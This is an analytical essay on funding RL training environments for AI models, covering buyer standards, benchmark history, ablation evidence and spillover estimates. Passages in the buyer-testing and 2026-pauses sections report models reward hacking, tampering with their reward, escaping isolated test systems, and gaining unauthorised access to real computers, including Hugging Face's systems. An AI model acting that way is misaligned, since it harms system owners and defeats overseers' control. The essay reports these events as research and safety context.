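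Anyone can use a freely released environment, but the leading developers probably won't be the first to do so. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect describes the company's platform as infrastructure for startups, large companies and newer AI developers, which lack the infrastructure that the biggest AI developers have built for themselves. Some developers do train on free environments. The developer of Avalon-M1 trained on many open-source environments after making significant repairs, and Alibaba trained on extended versions of collections that other groups had published. The original builders might not have recognised the changed versions.

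A benchmark gives developers a target but leaves them to find or make the training tasks. BlueDot Impact looked at the tests that companies publish with major new models and found that about half measure general abilities and the rest measure dangerous ones. It wants benchmarks for beneficial skills to fill the gap. Will Brown, also of Prime Intellect, says in the podcast that the same environment can serve as a test set or a training set. But careful developers remove known benchmark problems from their training data, as Chen and colleagues did, so calling a set of tasks a benchmark can make developers less likely to train on it. A funder who wants both uses should publish one set for training and keep a separate one private for testing.

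### What buyers test for

Training on a bad environment can make a model misbehave, as well as waste money. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have. In cybersecurity simulations, this model tended to break out of its isolated test system and attack other computers, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models went through the same simulations, and none misbehaved as much.

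This helps explain why buyers care so much about reward hacking. An outside team can look for it by telling strong models to get a high score without doing the task, then reading the attempts that succeed. The team can then close the loopholes it finds and repeat the process. It should also read high-scoring attempts by models that weren't given that instruction, since these show what training would reinforce.

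Ordinary software bugs can also train a model to do the wrong thing. Auriel W, who has worked on RL for Google's Gemini models, describes a simulated sales database that returns old records when it is busy. The model makes a sensible decision from the wrong information, gets a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In another example, a customer-support environment rewards the model for marking a ticket as resolved, even if the customer still has the problem. She also warns about leftovers from one attempt affecting the next, and about invented data that is much cleaner than real data.

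Auriel W's rule is that a builder whose environment fails more than 5% of the time should fix it before blaming the model. This standard is hard to meet on long tasks. If each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a fault, an attempt with 100 actions has a 9.5% chance of hitting at least one. To keep that chance below 5%, the builder has to cut the fault rate to about one in 2,000 actions.

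Buyers also want some early successes. The thresholds that Barber and Denain report range from one success in 128 attempts (0.8%) or in 64 (1.6%) to pass rates of 2% or 3%. A task with a true pass rate of 2% has a 27% chance of producing no success in 64 attempts and an 8% chance in 128, so a builder who discards every task that fails 64 times will lose many good ones.

A few tasks that a model always fails can still be useful in training. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because a model can start to learn from the hardest ones after it has improved on the others. But a task that no model passes may be impossible. One founder would keep such a task only if another person had solved it without seeing the answer. Anthropic found that tasks a model can't solve without cheating are among the largest contributors to misaligned behaviour,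 which gives it another reason to require this check. BlueDot advises builders to make a test too hard when in doubt. That suits a benchmark, which should last, but a model would learn nothing at first from a training set made up only of tasks it always fails.

Tasks should also share skills, so that progress on one helps with others. For pathogen detection, a builder might write separate tasks on removing poor-quality sequences, searching a reference database and recognising laboratory contamination, then write harder tasks that require all three. Unrelated puzzles about viruses would be easier to collect but probably less useful.

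Environments for cyber defence must also meet security requirements. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its less restricted models to use a hardened, isolated system with no internet access by default. Before a test, the testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. The instructions should tell the model not to access the internet, rather than say that it has no access, which might be false. These rules are for evaluations, but Anthropic plans to extend them, and a builder who ignores them risks quick rejection.

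BlueDot suggests showing a company a small batch of problems first, in the hope of getting an order for about 100. It thinks two people working full-time could finish the first batch in a month. A good pilot would show the developer a specific weakness in its model. Cai found weaknesses of this kind in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored within three points of each other on a finance task. GPT-5.5 was better at arithmetic and Opus 4.8 at method, so the two developers would need different training tasks. Cai's tests were private and nobody else can repeat them, but a developer's staff could check a similar finding about their own model in an afternoon.

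### Stricter buying and paused training in 2026

Model developers have become harder to sell to. Huxiu reports that they now calculate the return on what they buy and run ablations, which compare a model trained with a dataset to one trained without it. It also reports that they have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. A former employee of one supplier, who posts as SkyeSharkie, says that nearly all of the company's environments were rushed and broken, that managers discouraged staff from reporting bugs because reports reduced output, and that staff wrote tasks around the parts that still worked. This is one person's account of an unnamed company, though a researcher told Barber and Denain much the same about buggy copies of websites.

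Ablations should help developers identify good work, but they can miss a small effect. Suppose a developer trains a model with and without a donated set, then tests both versions on 200 tasks, and about 20% of attempts succeed. Chance could easily produce a difference of four percentage points, so a set that really adds three points might appear to add nothing, and the developer would drop it. The funder can reduce this risk by supplying a large private test set along with the training tasks.

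Chinese developers also differ in their buying habits, according to Huxiu's sources. DeepSeek employs people to buy data, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba bought more from outside in 2026. MiniMax has only recently begun to set up a purchasing process, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, seldom buys. Moonshot therefore looks unlikely to buy an environment, but it might be more likely to use one released for free.

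Even an environment that a developer has accepted can go unused. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments in its production training for about a month, so any outside environment that arrived then would have had to wait, regardless of its quality. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and it required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It doesn't say how many of the flagged environments came from suppliers.

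Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks over the summer, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The pause applied to models it had not yet released. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolation (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitoring tool.

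OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in RL on the latest models it intended to release. In August its largest planned RL run was also on hold, and many other workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, which is mildly good news for people building environments that teach safety research. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the monitored activity, so training on environments with tools now takes more compute.

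A pause doesn't always reduce the months gained. In the running example, ordinary progress needs two months to supply the 4 points that the environment doesn't, so training on the environment can start up to two months late without reducing the gain. Each further month of delay reduces the gain by a month, until none is left by month 5. A funder working on cyber defence should allow for such delays, since cyber environments are the most likely to face extra review.

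### Finding out what happened to the tasks

Barber and Denain asked one founder how customers used the company's environments, and the founder thought the question would be "pretty hard to answer". Developers change their training methods over time and may buy tasks months before they need them. They also prefer to keep their training priorities secret.

A funder can ask for better information in the contract, and has more chance of getting it in return for free tasks than a supplier has as a condition of sale. These terms would be the most useful:

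- The developer reports how many of the tasks entered a training run, how many attempts the model made at them, and when. This can be a confidential report with the model's name left out.
- If the developer runs an ablation, it shares the change in score on a test set that the funder supplies.
- If it rejects the environment, it gives the reason and some examples of failed attempts.
- The funder holds back part of its payment to the builder until training starts.

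The last of these needs care because a builder whose payment depends on something only the developer controls may ask for more money or choose a skill that developers already want. Paying the builder when the work passes the developer's tests would be fairer. The developer's lawyers may object to any report on training runs, but a yes-or-no answer after six months would still be useful.

Without such terms, the funder can look for traces in the finished model. To check whether models had seen a benchmark (described below), OpenAI had one model question another to draw out details that the second could have learned only in training. A funder could do the same after putting unusual invented names in its private tasks. A model that produces the names has probably seen the tasks, but one that doesn't may still have been trained on them, because RL strengthens the model's own successful attempts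 and doesn't require it to memorise the instructions.

### SWE-bench as a target

SWE-bench is the clearest example of outsiders giving developers a target. University researchers released the benchmark in 2023. In each problem, a model must fix a reported bug in one of 12 Python projects, and hidden tests check the repair. Palazzolo reports in *Why Coding Assistants Are Improving; OpenAI’s ‘Russian Doll’ Data Center* that Ofir Press, a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, worked on both SWE-bench and a coding assistant called SWE-agent.

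OpenAI then took over part of the work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company wanted to track how well models could do software engineering on their own, as part of its safety framework. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and kept 500. The resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard part of model announcements. The Decoder describes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers competing for small leads on it.

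The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% in the summer of 2025 to 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the instructions never mention, so many correct repairs failed.

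That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If models failed all of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, leaving little room for improvement. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for the real fix. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the entire rise over the previous six months. The rise may still be real, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems, but six points is too small a change to interpret.

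OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini needed only a problem's ID number. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, since a leaked benchmark can make competitors look better than they are. Whatever its motive, a developer can stop using a benchmark that outsiders built.

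OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The data company Scale AI had released it with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

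The high score is a little suspicious. OpenAI's automated review judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, including 4.1% whose main fault was tests so weak that even an incomplete repair could pass. Even counting those as passable, a model could pass at most 76.7% of the tasks without a lucky guess or outside knowledge, and the best model scored higher. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required or remembered the original code. OpenAI had also found some leaked tasks in this benchmark, though far fewer than in SWE-bench Verified.

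### FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and Terminal-Bench

The other well-known precedents differ mainly in how close the developer was to the benchmark. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and OpenAI paid for it. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch AI said the company had agreed not to train on them. Earlier models solved under 2% of the problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3, and scores have risen a lot since then. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in 2025, so the amount of computing and the version of the model clearly mattered. FrontierMath is weak evidence that outsiders can redirect a developer, because OpenAI commissioned the benchmark itself.

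OpenAI trained a preview version of o3 on most of the public practice puzzles from ARC-AGI, a rare confirmed case of a frontier developer training on outsiders' tasks. François Chollet published ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, in 2019, and a prize fund later offered more than $1 million for progress on it. Language models did very badly on it for years, until the o3 preview scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with far more computing. Nobody published a score for the same model without the practice puzzles, so the training's effect on the score is unknown. A harder second version came out in 2025, and by early 2026 the best models scored more than 80% on that as well.

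Researchers at Stanford and the Laude Institute, a non-profit, built Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks. Developers soon began reporting their new models' scores on it. The best score on its second version rose from about 50% in late 2025 to above 75% a few months later. Some of that rise may not come from training. In his or her notes, tomwong001 mentions a case in which a new prompt and new software around GPT-5.2-Codex raised its score without any change to the model.

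None of these rising scores shows that the benchmark caused the progress. Developers were spending far more on RL over the same period, and customers wanted better coding models whether or not anyone published a test. Code was also easy to check and, as Cai notes, public projects keep supplying new examples.

Training environments such as those in *SWE-Master* now use SWE-bench's all-or-nothing scoring rule, so the benchmark seems to have affected how developers train models to code. This shared rule is better evidence of the benchmark's influence than models' scores are. Determining whether models learned to code any sooner because of the benchmark would require knowing what developers would have built without it.

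A benchmark for pathogen detection would have much less commercial demand, so its sponsor couldn't assume that developers would compete on it as they did on SWE-bench. The sponsor could record scores on several related biology skills before publishing the benchmark, then check whether the skill it tests improved faster than the others. It could also ask suppliers whether anyone had started ordering pathogen detection tasks. If a year passed with no orders and no developer reporting a score, the sponsor should set u close to zero for the benchmark route and offer the training tasks to developers directly.

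## How much new tasks move the targeted skill and other skills

Once a developer trains on an outside environment, the months gained depend on g, the number of points the training adds to the targeted skill. Developers almost never publish g for a single environment. Researchers can measure it with an ablation, which compares training with and without the new tasks. They have done this many times with small models and at least once with a large one. The results help to estimate g and spillover, the improvement in skills the environment doesn't target.

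### Apple's experiment with 849 models

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) reports a very large experiment of this kind from Apple. The team had an AI model write 64 apps for purposes such as shopping, finance and messaging. The apps had 10,472 tools for reading and changing their data. The team generated 458,752 tasks in these apps and trained 849 models on different subsets of them. The models had 2, 4, 9 or 27 billion weights, so all were far smaller than frontier models.

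The subsets differed in four ways:

- **A** is the number of apps.
- **T** is the number of different instructions per app.
- **S** is the number of starting databases for each instruction. For example, the model might have to buy the same red mug from several different accounts.
- **D** is the amount of data in each database. At D = 1 the database holds little more than the task requires, and higher values add irrelevant records that the model has to search through.

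The number of tasks is A × T × S. After training, Szot and colleagues tested each model on AppWorld, a benchmark from another group, and on four new apps from Apple's own generator. They combined the results into one score, where 0 is the result of the model before this training and 1 is the best result any of the models achieved.

For the 9-billion-parameter model, eight apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, but 64 apps were clearly better from 4,096 tasks upwards. One database per instruction was best for small task sets and four for the largest. Irrelevant records also helped a lot in large sets. Even 1,024 tasks per app used only about half of a typical app's tools, so a lack of things left to practise doesn't explain why training on fewer apps fell behind.

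Szot and colleagues fitted this formula to the scores:

score = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with more apps, databases and irrelevant data. The second is the share of that ceiling the model reaches, which depends on the number of instructions per app. The other five symbols are constants that the team fitted separately for each model size.

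For the 9-billion model, c₀ is −0.25, c_A is 0.236, b₀ is −0.41, b_T is 0.495 and ν is 1.46. With one database per instruction and D = 2, the formula gives these scores:

| Starting set | Score | Twice as many instructions per app | Twice as many apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 apps with 8 instructions each | 0.434 | 0.506 | 0.467 |
| 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each | 0.751 | 0.755 | 0.790 |

In the small set, doubling the instructions helps more than doubling the apps. In the large set, the model has already reached 98% of its ceiling, so doubling the instructions adds almost nothing, and doubling the apps adds nearly nine times as much.

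The team tested the formula by fitting it without the quarter of training runs that used the most compute, then predicting those runs' scores. Some of those runs used 16 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285, compared with 0.1706 for a formula that counted only tasks.

That difference matters when a builder has to choose between two task sets of the same size. Szot and colleagues compared two sets of 32,768 tasks. One had 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each. The other had 64 apps with 128 instructions each, four databases per instruction and more irrelevant data. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the formula gives 0.75 for the first set and 0.83 for the second. This gap of 0.08 is much smaller than an error of 0.17 but larger than an error of 0.03. On AppWorld's harder tasks, the model succeeded 53.0% of the time after training on the first set and 56.2%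 after training on the second.

In the formula, doubling the irrelevant data raises the ceiling exactly as much as doubling the number of apps, which is suspicious because irrelevant data is much easier to generate than a new app. The main comparison stopped at D = 4, so builders have little reason to expect that they can keep adding irrelevant data instead of new apps.

### The same training, measured on four tests

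Szot and colleagues also gave the models two more outside benchmarks, BFCL and ASTRA-Bench, which they hadn't used to fit the formula. This table shows how many percentage points each model gained from training on the more varied set of 32,768 tasks:

| Test | 4 billion weights | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New apps from Apple's own generator | 55.7 | 61.5 | 48.0 |
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 30.3 | 29.8 | 12.6 |
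| BFCL, tasks with several turns | 21.5 | 10.6 | 7.1 |
| ASTRA-Bench, hardest setting | 14.9 | 3.7 | −0.9 |

For the largest model, g is 48 points on one test and slightly negative on another. A builder who holds back some of its own tasks as a test will get a number like the 48. Mercor's 11-point gain for a Qwen model was also measured on tasks Mercor had prepared. Such a number is the right measure only if people need the model to do exactly that kind of task. A funder who cares about a broader skill should use a test built by someone other than the builder of the training tasks.

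Larger models gained less on the three outside benchmarks, partly because they started with higher scores. The 27-billion-parameter model could already do 61.5% of the AppWorld tasks, and training removed 33% of its failures, not much less than the 36% and 40% for the two smaller models. But on BFCL, the share of failures removed fell from 30% for the smallest model to 16% for the largest, so higher starting scores don't fully explain the smaller gains.

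Imitation may be another. RL on hundreds of models would have cost too much, so GLM-5.2, a stronger model, attempted each task up to four times, and the smaller models learned to reproduce its first successful attempt. A model has less to learn from a teacher that is only slightly better. In RL, a model learns from its own successes, so a teacher's ability doesn't limit it.

The sizes of these gains are therefore a poor guide to g at the frontier. Extrapolating with the formula doesn't work either, because its constants change erratically with model size. The exponent ν is 20 for the smallest model and 0.05 for the largest, so nobody can work out a plausible value for a model ten times larger. The finding about variety is more reliable, since it held when Szot and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with another group's generated tasks. Fewer apps again worked better for sets of up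 to 512 tasks, and 32 apps worked better than 16 for 1,024 tasks.

### Variety in reinforcement learning

Variety also matters in RL experiments. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used RL to train models with 4 to 14 billion weights. They measured each model's loss, the negative logarithm of its success rate, and fitted curves showing how the loss falls as one ingredient of the training set increases. For a curve with exponent α, doubling the ingredient multiplies the part of the loss that the ingredient can remove by 2^−α.

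| Ingredient | Exponent | Reduction from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds, such as new code repositories, apps or websites | 0.44 | 26% |
| Versions of a world with different tools or rules | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15% to 17% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Starting contents only | 0.07 | 5% |

In all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject that He and colleagues tried, environments mattered more than tasks, and tasks mattered more than attempts. They are confident in this order but not in the exact exponents. In one comparison with the same compute and total number of environments, replacing 64 versions of one code repository with eight versions of each of eight repositories raised success on unfamiliar repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%. They also found that adding tasks does almost nothing when there are very few environments.

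The two studies found different effects from new starting data. In Apple's experiment, pairing the same instruction with several databases helped in large sets, while He's team found that changing only an environment's contents had very little effect. Apple's databases may have differed more from each other, or imitation may benefit more from this kind of variety than RL does. Until someone finds out why the results differ, builders should treat new data as a cheap supplement to new software.

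He and colleagues also calculated that a new world was the best purchase until its full cost reached about $40, roughly 220 times the $0.18 or so that each generated task cost. At human builders' prices, a $20,000 copy of a website costs 10 to 100 times as much as a typical task, and a $300,000 copy of a complex product costs 150 to 1,500 times as much. If the 220-fold ratio holds at those prices, which is far from certain, a funder should usually buy copies of several simple programs before a copy of one complex product.

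Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 small environments by hand, for tasks including sorting lists, solving sudoku and finding integrals. Each can generate unlimited problems and moves on to harder ones when the model succeeds at least 90% of the time. They trained four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these environments and tested them on 50 others. All four did better when trained on more environments. The supply of problems can't explain this, since even one environment never runs out of them.

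They then took a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU hours on the same problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by 0.49 points, while about 1,100 GPU hours on the 400 new environments raised it by 3.37 points. Anyone who gives a developer more of the training problems it already has should expect a small gain like the first.

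Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in coding in a Meta study, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*. They trained one model on 25,000 real programming problems and another on 81,000. Both stopped improving early, and the extra problems brought little benefit. The team also generated 20,000 problems, divided equally among four environments. Depending on the environment, the model had to write a program from examples, work out a program's input from its output, predict the output from the input, or find an input that makes a program fail a test. A Llama model with 8 billion weights did better in maths after training on these problems than after training on the 25,000 real ones, and it solved more coding problems when it had ten tries at each.

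Among training sets of 3,036 problems, those of medium difficulty gave the best overall results. Models trained on easy problems improved quickly but did less well on harder tests, while those trained on hard problems learned slowly because they rarely succeeded. A small-model experiment can therefore understate g if the tasks suit a frontier model, or overstate it if they suit the small model.

### What carries over to frontier models

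*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a test on a much larger model that was close to the leading models of its time. DeepSeek took a version that had not yet had RL and trained it only on generated tasks. Its scores rose substantially on three outside benchmarks of tool use, τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. A comparison model whose RL had covered only coding and search did not improve on the same benchmarks.

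This is the best public evidence that generated environments can teach a large model skills it can use in unfamiliar software. It also shows that a developer's heavy spending on coding doesn't automatically develop other skills. The tasks were hard enough to be useful, since an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% of a sample at the first attempt and the best competing model solved 62%. But DeepSeek tested the generated tasks together, so we can't tell what any one of the 1,827 environments contributed. A funder's tasks would also be mixed with many others, so a model would probably learn less from them than if they were its first RL tasks.

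How much new tasks move a skill depends on what the training mixture already contains. Suppose $10 million buys 16 new software packages with tasks, and a developer already trains on 200,000 environments, as MiniMax did. On He's curve for new worlds, going from 200,000 to 200,016 reduces the removable loss by less than 0.01%. If only four of the 200,000 exercise the targeted skill, going from four to 20 would halve the removable loss for that skill. These figures aren't forecasts, because the team fitted the curve to far smaller collections and never to a single skill within a large mixture. Still, they show how the same tasks could barely affect a model's general ability but substantially improve a neglected skill.

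It is also unknown whether RL teaches new abilities or mostly helps a model combine old ones. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) proposes the second, with imitation improving the individual steps and RL mainly shaping how the model chooses and coordinates them in a long task. If that is right, an environment would most help a model that can already carry out each step but has trouble choosing and coordinating them. A model that can't read sequencing data at all would first need examples to imitate.

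Until a developer shares its own comparison, a funder can estimate g like this:

1. Get a test from someone who didn't build the training tasks, in software that the tasks don't use.
2. Choose open models of at least three sizes, and train two copies of each with RL. One copy trains on a general mixture of tasks. In the other copy's mixture, the new tasks replace some of the general ones, so that both use the same compute.
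3. Compare the gains with the models' starting scores. If the gain shrinks as the starting score rises, continue that trend to the score of the current frontier model.
4. Calculate the months gained for several values of g, including zero.

Suppose the three models gain 12, 8 and 5 points, and the frontier model starts well above all of them. The funder might consider gains of 0, 3 and 5 points equally likely for the frontier model. If the skill improves by 2 points a month and no substitute is coming soon, those gains equal 0, 1.5 and 2.5 months of progress, or 1.3 months on average. Using the smallest model's 12-point gain would have given an estimate of six months.

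Such experiments are cheap compared with a $10 million project. Zeng's 1,100 GPU hours would cost about $2,200 at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for similar chips. Larger models and long tasks would cost many times more, but a funder could run the experiment on the first few hundred tasks before paying for the rest.

### When other skills improve too

An environment changes a model's capability profile only if it advances the targeted skill by more months of progress than it advances other skills. Suppose an environment adds 6 points to the targeted skill, which improves by 2 points a month, and 1.5 points to another skill, which improves by 3 points a month. The targeted skill gains three months and the other gains half a month, so the targeted skill's relative gain is 2.5 months.

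If the spillover is **h** points and the other skill improves by **q** points a month, the relative gain is

g/r − h/q.

The comparison has to be in months of progress, because a skill that improves slowly can take months to gain a few points. If the other skill improved by only half a point a month, the same 1.5 points would equal three months of progress, and the relative gain would be zero.

The right skill to compare against depends on the project's purpose. For repairing software flaws, the obvious comparison is exploiting them, since both start with finding the flaw. In the earlier example, speeding up repair by three months had a 12.5% chance of making it arrive first. If practice at repair also speeds up exploiting by half a month, that chance falls to about 10%, and if it speeds up exploiting by the same three months, the chance falls to zero. A builder might reduce this risk by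 starting each task with a description of the flaw, so that the model practises only the repair.

If a developer would have made a similar environment a month later, an outside-built one adds little to the targeted skill. It also does little harm through spillover to other skills, because the developer's environment would probably have spilled over in the same way.

New tasks also take compute from other skills, which offsets a little of the spillover. If the tasks use 2% of the attempts in a three-month training run, other skills lose the equivalent of almost two days of training.

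The evidence is mixed on whether practising one skill improves others. DeepSeek's model gained nothing on tool use from practice in coding and search, but Zeng's sudoku and sorting exercises improved results in maths, coding and logic. *SPADE* (2026) reviews several other studies in which more environments led to better results on other tasks, including one where practice on 3,255 generated terminal tasks carried over to Terminal-Bench 2.0. When Sancaktar and colleagues added generated coding problems to real ones, two of their three models improved in maths, while the third stayed about the same or got slightly worse.

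Variety in the training environments creates a dilemma because it may increase both g and the spillover. In Sancaktar's study, dividing 20,000 problems among four environments instead of one improved a model's maths, although none of the four was about maths, and slightly lowered its first-try success rate in coding. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that practice in environments with different rules and tools is what makes an AI agent good at unfamiliar work.

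A funder can try to improve the targeted skill without improving other skills too much by varying only the parts of the tasks that matter for that skill. For pathogen detection, that would mean using data from different laboratories and sequencing machines, different kinds of contamination and different reference databases. Adding logic puzzles might also raise the model's score on pathogen tasks, but it would raise many other scores too.

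The experiment for estimating g can also measure spillover at little extra cost. The trained models already exist, so the funder only has to test both copies on more skills, such as general coding, mathematics and the most dangerous neighbouring skill.

### Whether such work speeds up AI in general

Some people who work on AI risk think that building environments for safety mostly speeds up AI. In an online exchange in November 2025, one of them predicted that if newcomers were urged to found AI safety organisations, many would make vaguely "safety-adjacent" environments and sell them to the big developers. The critic guessed that this would make things worse, and was fairly confident that it wouldn't make them much better. The critic expected most of these environments to just make models more helpful and serve as general training data. For example, a team might present an environment for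 navigating Wikipedia as a way to reduce false statements, when it would mainly make the model more capable. The critic was more interested in environments related to monitoring AI systems.

Another participant thought such work did more good than harm, but that experienced safety researchers could usually do something better. This participant wanted models to lie less and to stop taking unrequested actions that weaken security. A model that deliberately wrote insecure code would be hard to catch now, because models so often write it by accident. If accidents became rare, a monitor could flag every case of insecure code. The participant also suspected, but was unsure, that less flattery and fewer false reports of success would help safety research more than other AI research, because safety results are often harder to check.

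The defender worried most that better-behaved models could make AI companies look more careful than they are and prevent small incidents that would have served as warnings. But the companies have their own reasons to build the environments that most improve their image, so outside work may make little difference.

The two had different environments in mind, and much of their disagreement is about which kind people would build. Commercial demand supports the critic's prediction, since coding and office work sell best and a startup has to build what its customers want. A philanthropic funder doesn't have to follow that demand, and it can also test a claim like the one about Wikipedia. If training in an environment brings a model's gains in accuracy forward by one month but its general research ability forward by two, the critic is right about that environment.

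BlueDot Impact's test for choosing a target skill is that reaching it should make AI development go better without advancing general abilities that people could misuse. It uses this test to distinguish Python, a general skill, from TransformerLens, a tool for safety research.

The test is hard to pass, even for problems that safety researchers notice in their own work. To find good targets, BlueDot suggests asking these researchers to record every AI tool failure for a couple of weeks. They might report a tool inventing citations, failing to trace signals through a model's layers, or needing ten exchanges to understand how a code project is organised. Only tracing signals is specific to safety research. Researchers and programmers everywhere have the other two problems, so AI developers have plenty of reason to fix them. Even practice with TransformerLens would teach a model some general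 programming, so it makes sense to treat the test as a matter of degree and measure the relative gain in months.

Measurement also helps against wishful thinking. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* points out that most of the ways work might advance safety more than general ability lie in the future. People can therefore argue for almost any conclusion, and will be tempted to decide that their own work is good. A funder can guard against this by deciding beforehand what result would end the project, such as general coding gaining more than half as many months as the targeted skill.

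Forethought answers the objection by sorting applications by how close they are to AI research. Automated negotiation tools are far from it. They could speed up AI by adding to excitement and attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small, so the benefits of a well-chosen tool should outweigh it.

Applications such as automated research are harder to judge because progress in one field may help automate another. For these, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole arrived later. The answer depends on how much someone values delay and may change over time. As more of what matters in the world comes to depend on AI applications, going without the helpful ones does more harm.

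By this reasoning, detecting pathogens in sewage is an easy case, but AI safety research is difficult because planning experiments, writing training code and interpreting results are also most of the work of making AI more capable. A funder who still wants to support safety research can best defend tasks that capability researchers would have little use for, such as checking whether a model has hidden a behaviour from its testers.

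If a $10 million project added 1% to a developer's yearly spending on environments, and this brought 1% more progress that year, AI in general would be nearly four days ahead at the end of the year. This estimate is probably too high, because environments are only one source of progress and extra ones bring diminishing returns. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, argues that better environments mostly sustain the existing trend, which also suggests a smaller effect.

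With a 25% chance of uptake, a project would be expected to speed up AI in general by about one day, and a targeted skill with a relative gain of 2.5 months by about 19 days. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is very dangerous could still reject that trade-off, particularly if many funders start similar projects. A project with a relative gain near zero would still have the expected one-day general speed-up, with almost no gain in the targeted skill to offset it.

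A funder in that position can help safety research in other ways. A commenter on *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* ranks computing power and access to models first among the things that automated safety work will need. The commenter thinks they are necessary in more possible futures than anything else on the list, and that paying for them carries less risk of speeding up the wrong things.

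## Putting the estimate together for three projects

Suppose a funder has $5 million for each of three projects. One would teach models to patch software flaws, another to reproduce published alignment experiments, and the third to advise on forecasts or negotiations. At typical prices, $5 million buys 2,500 to 25,000 tasks, or fewer after paying for the software around them.

All the inputs in this table are assumptions, and some have much better support than others. The last four rows follow from the months-gained formula.

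| | Patching flaws | Alignment experiments | Forecasting or negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points short of a useful level (x) | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Ordinary progress in points a month (r) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Points the environment adds (g) | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Months until a substitute (s) | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Chance of uptake (u) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Skill arrives without the project | month 2 | month 5 | month 10 |
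| Skill arrives with it | month 2 | month 3 | month 6 |
| Months gained if a developer uses it | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Expected months gained | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The patching project gains nothing because ordinary progress takes two months to add the other 6 points, and by then the substitute has arrived. The formula assumes that training on the environment starts immediately. The alignment project keeps its full gain only if training starts by month 3, which is very little time to build thousands of tasks and get a developer to test them. If training starts in month 4, the gain falls to one month. The forecasting or negotiation project has until month 6 to start training.

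### Patching software flaws

The size of x depends on how strictly the patches are checked. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by Northwestern University researchers of AI patches for 112 real security bugs. The newest Claude model tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but passed the tests that the software's maintainers had written for the real fix only about 61% of the time. If defenders need a model that passes those tests 71% of the time, x is 10. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. Its top three agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks, but solved only about half when the patch also had to survive related attacks and leave the program's normal behaviour unchanged.

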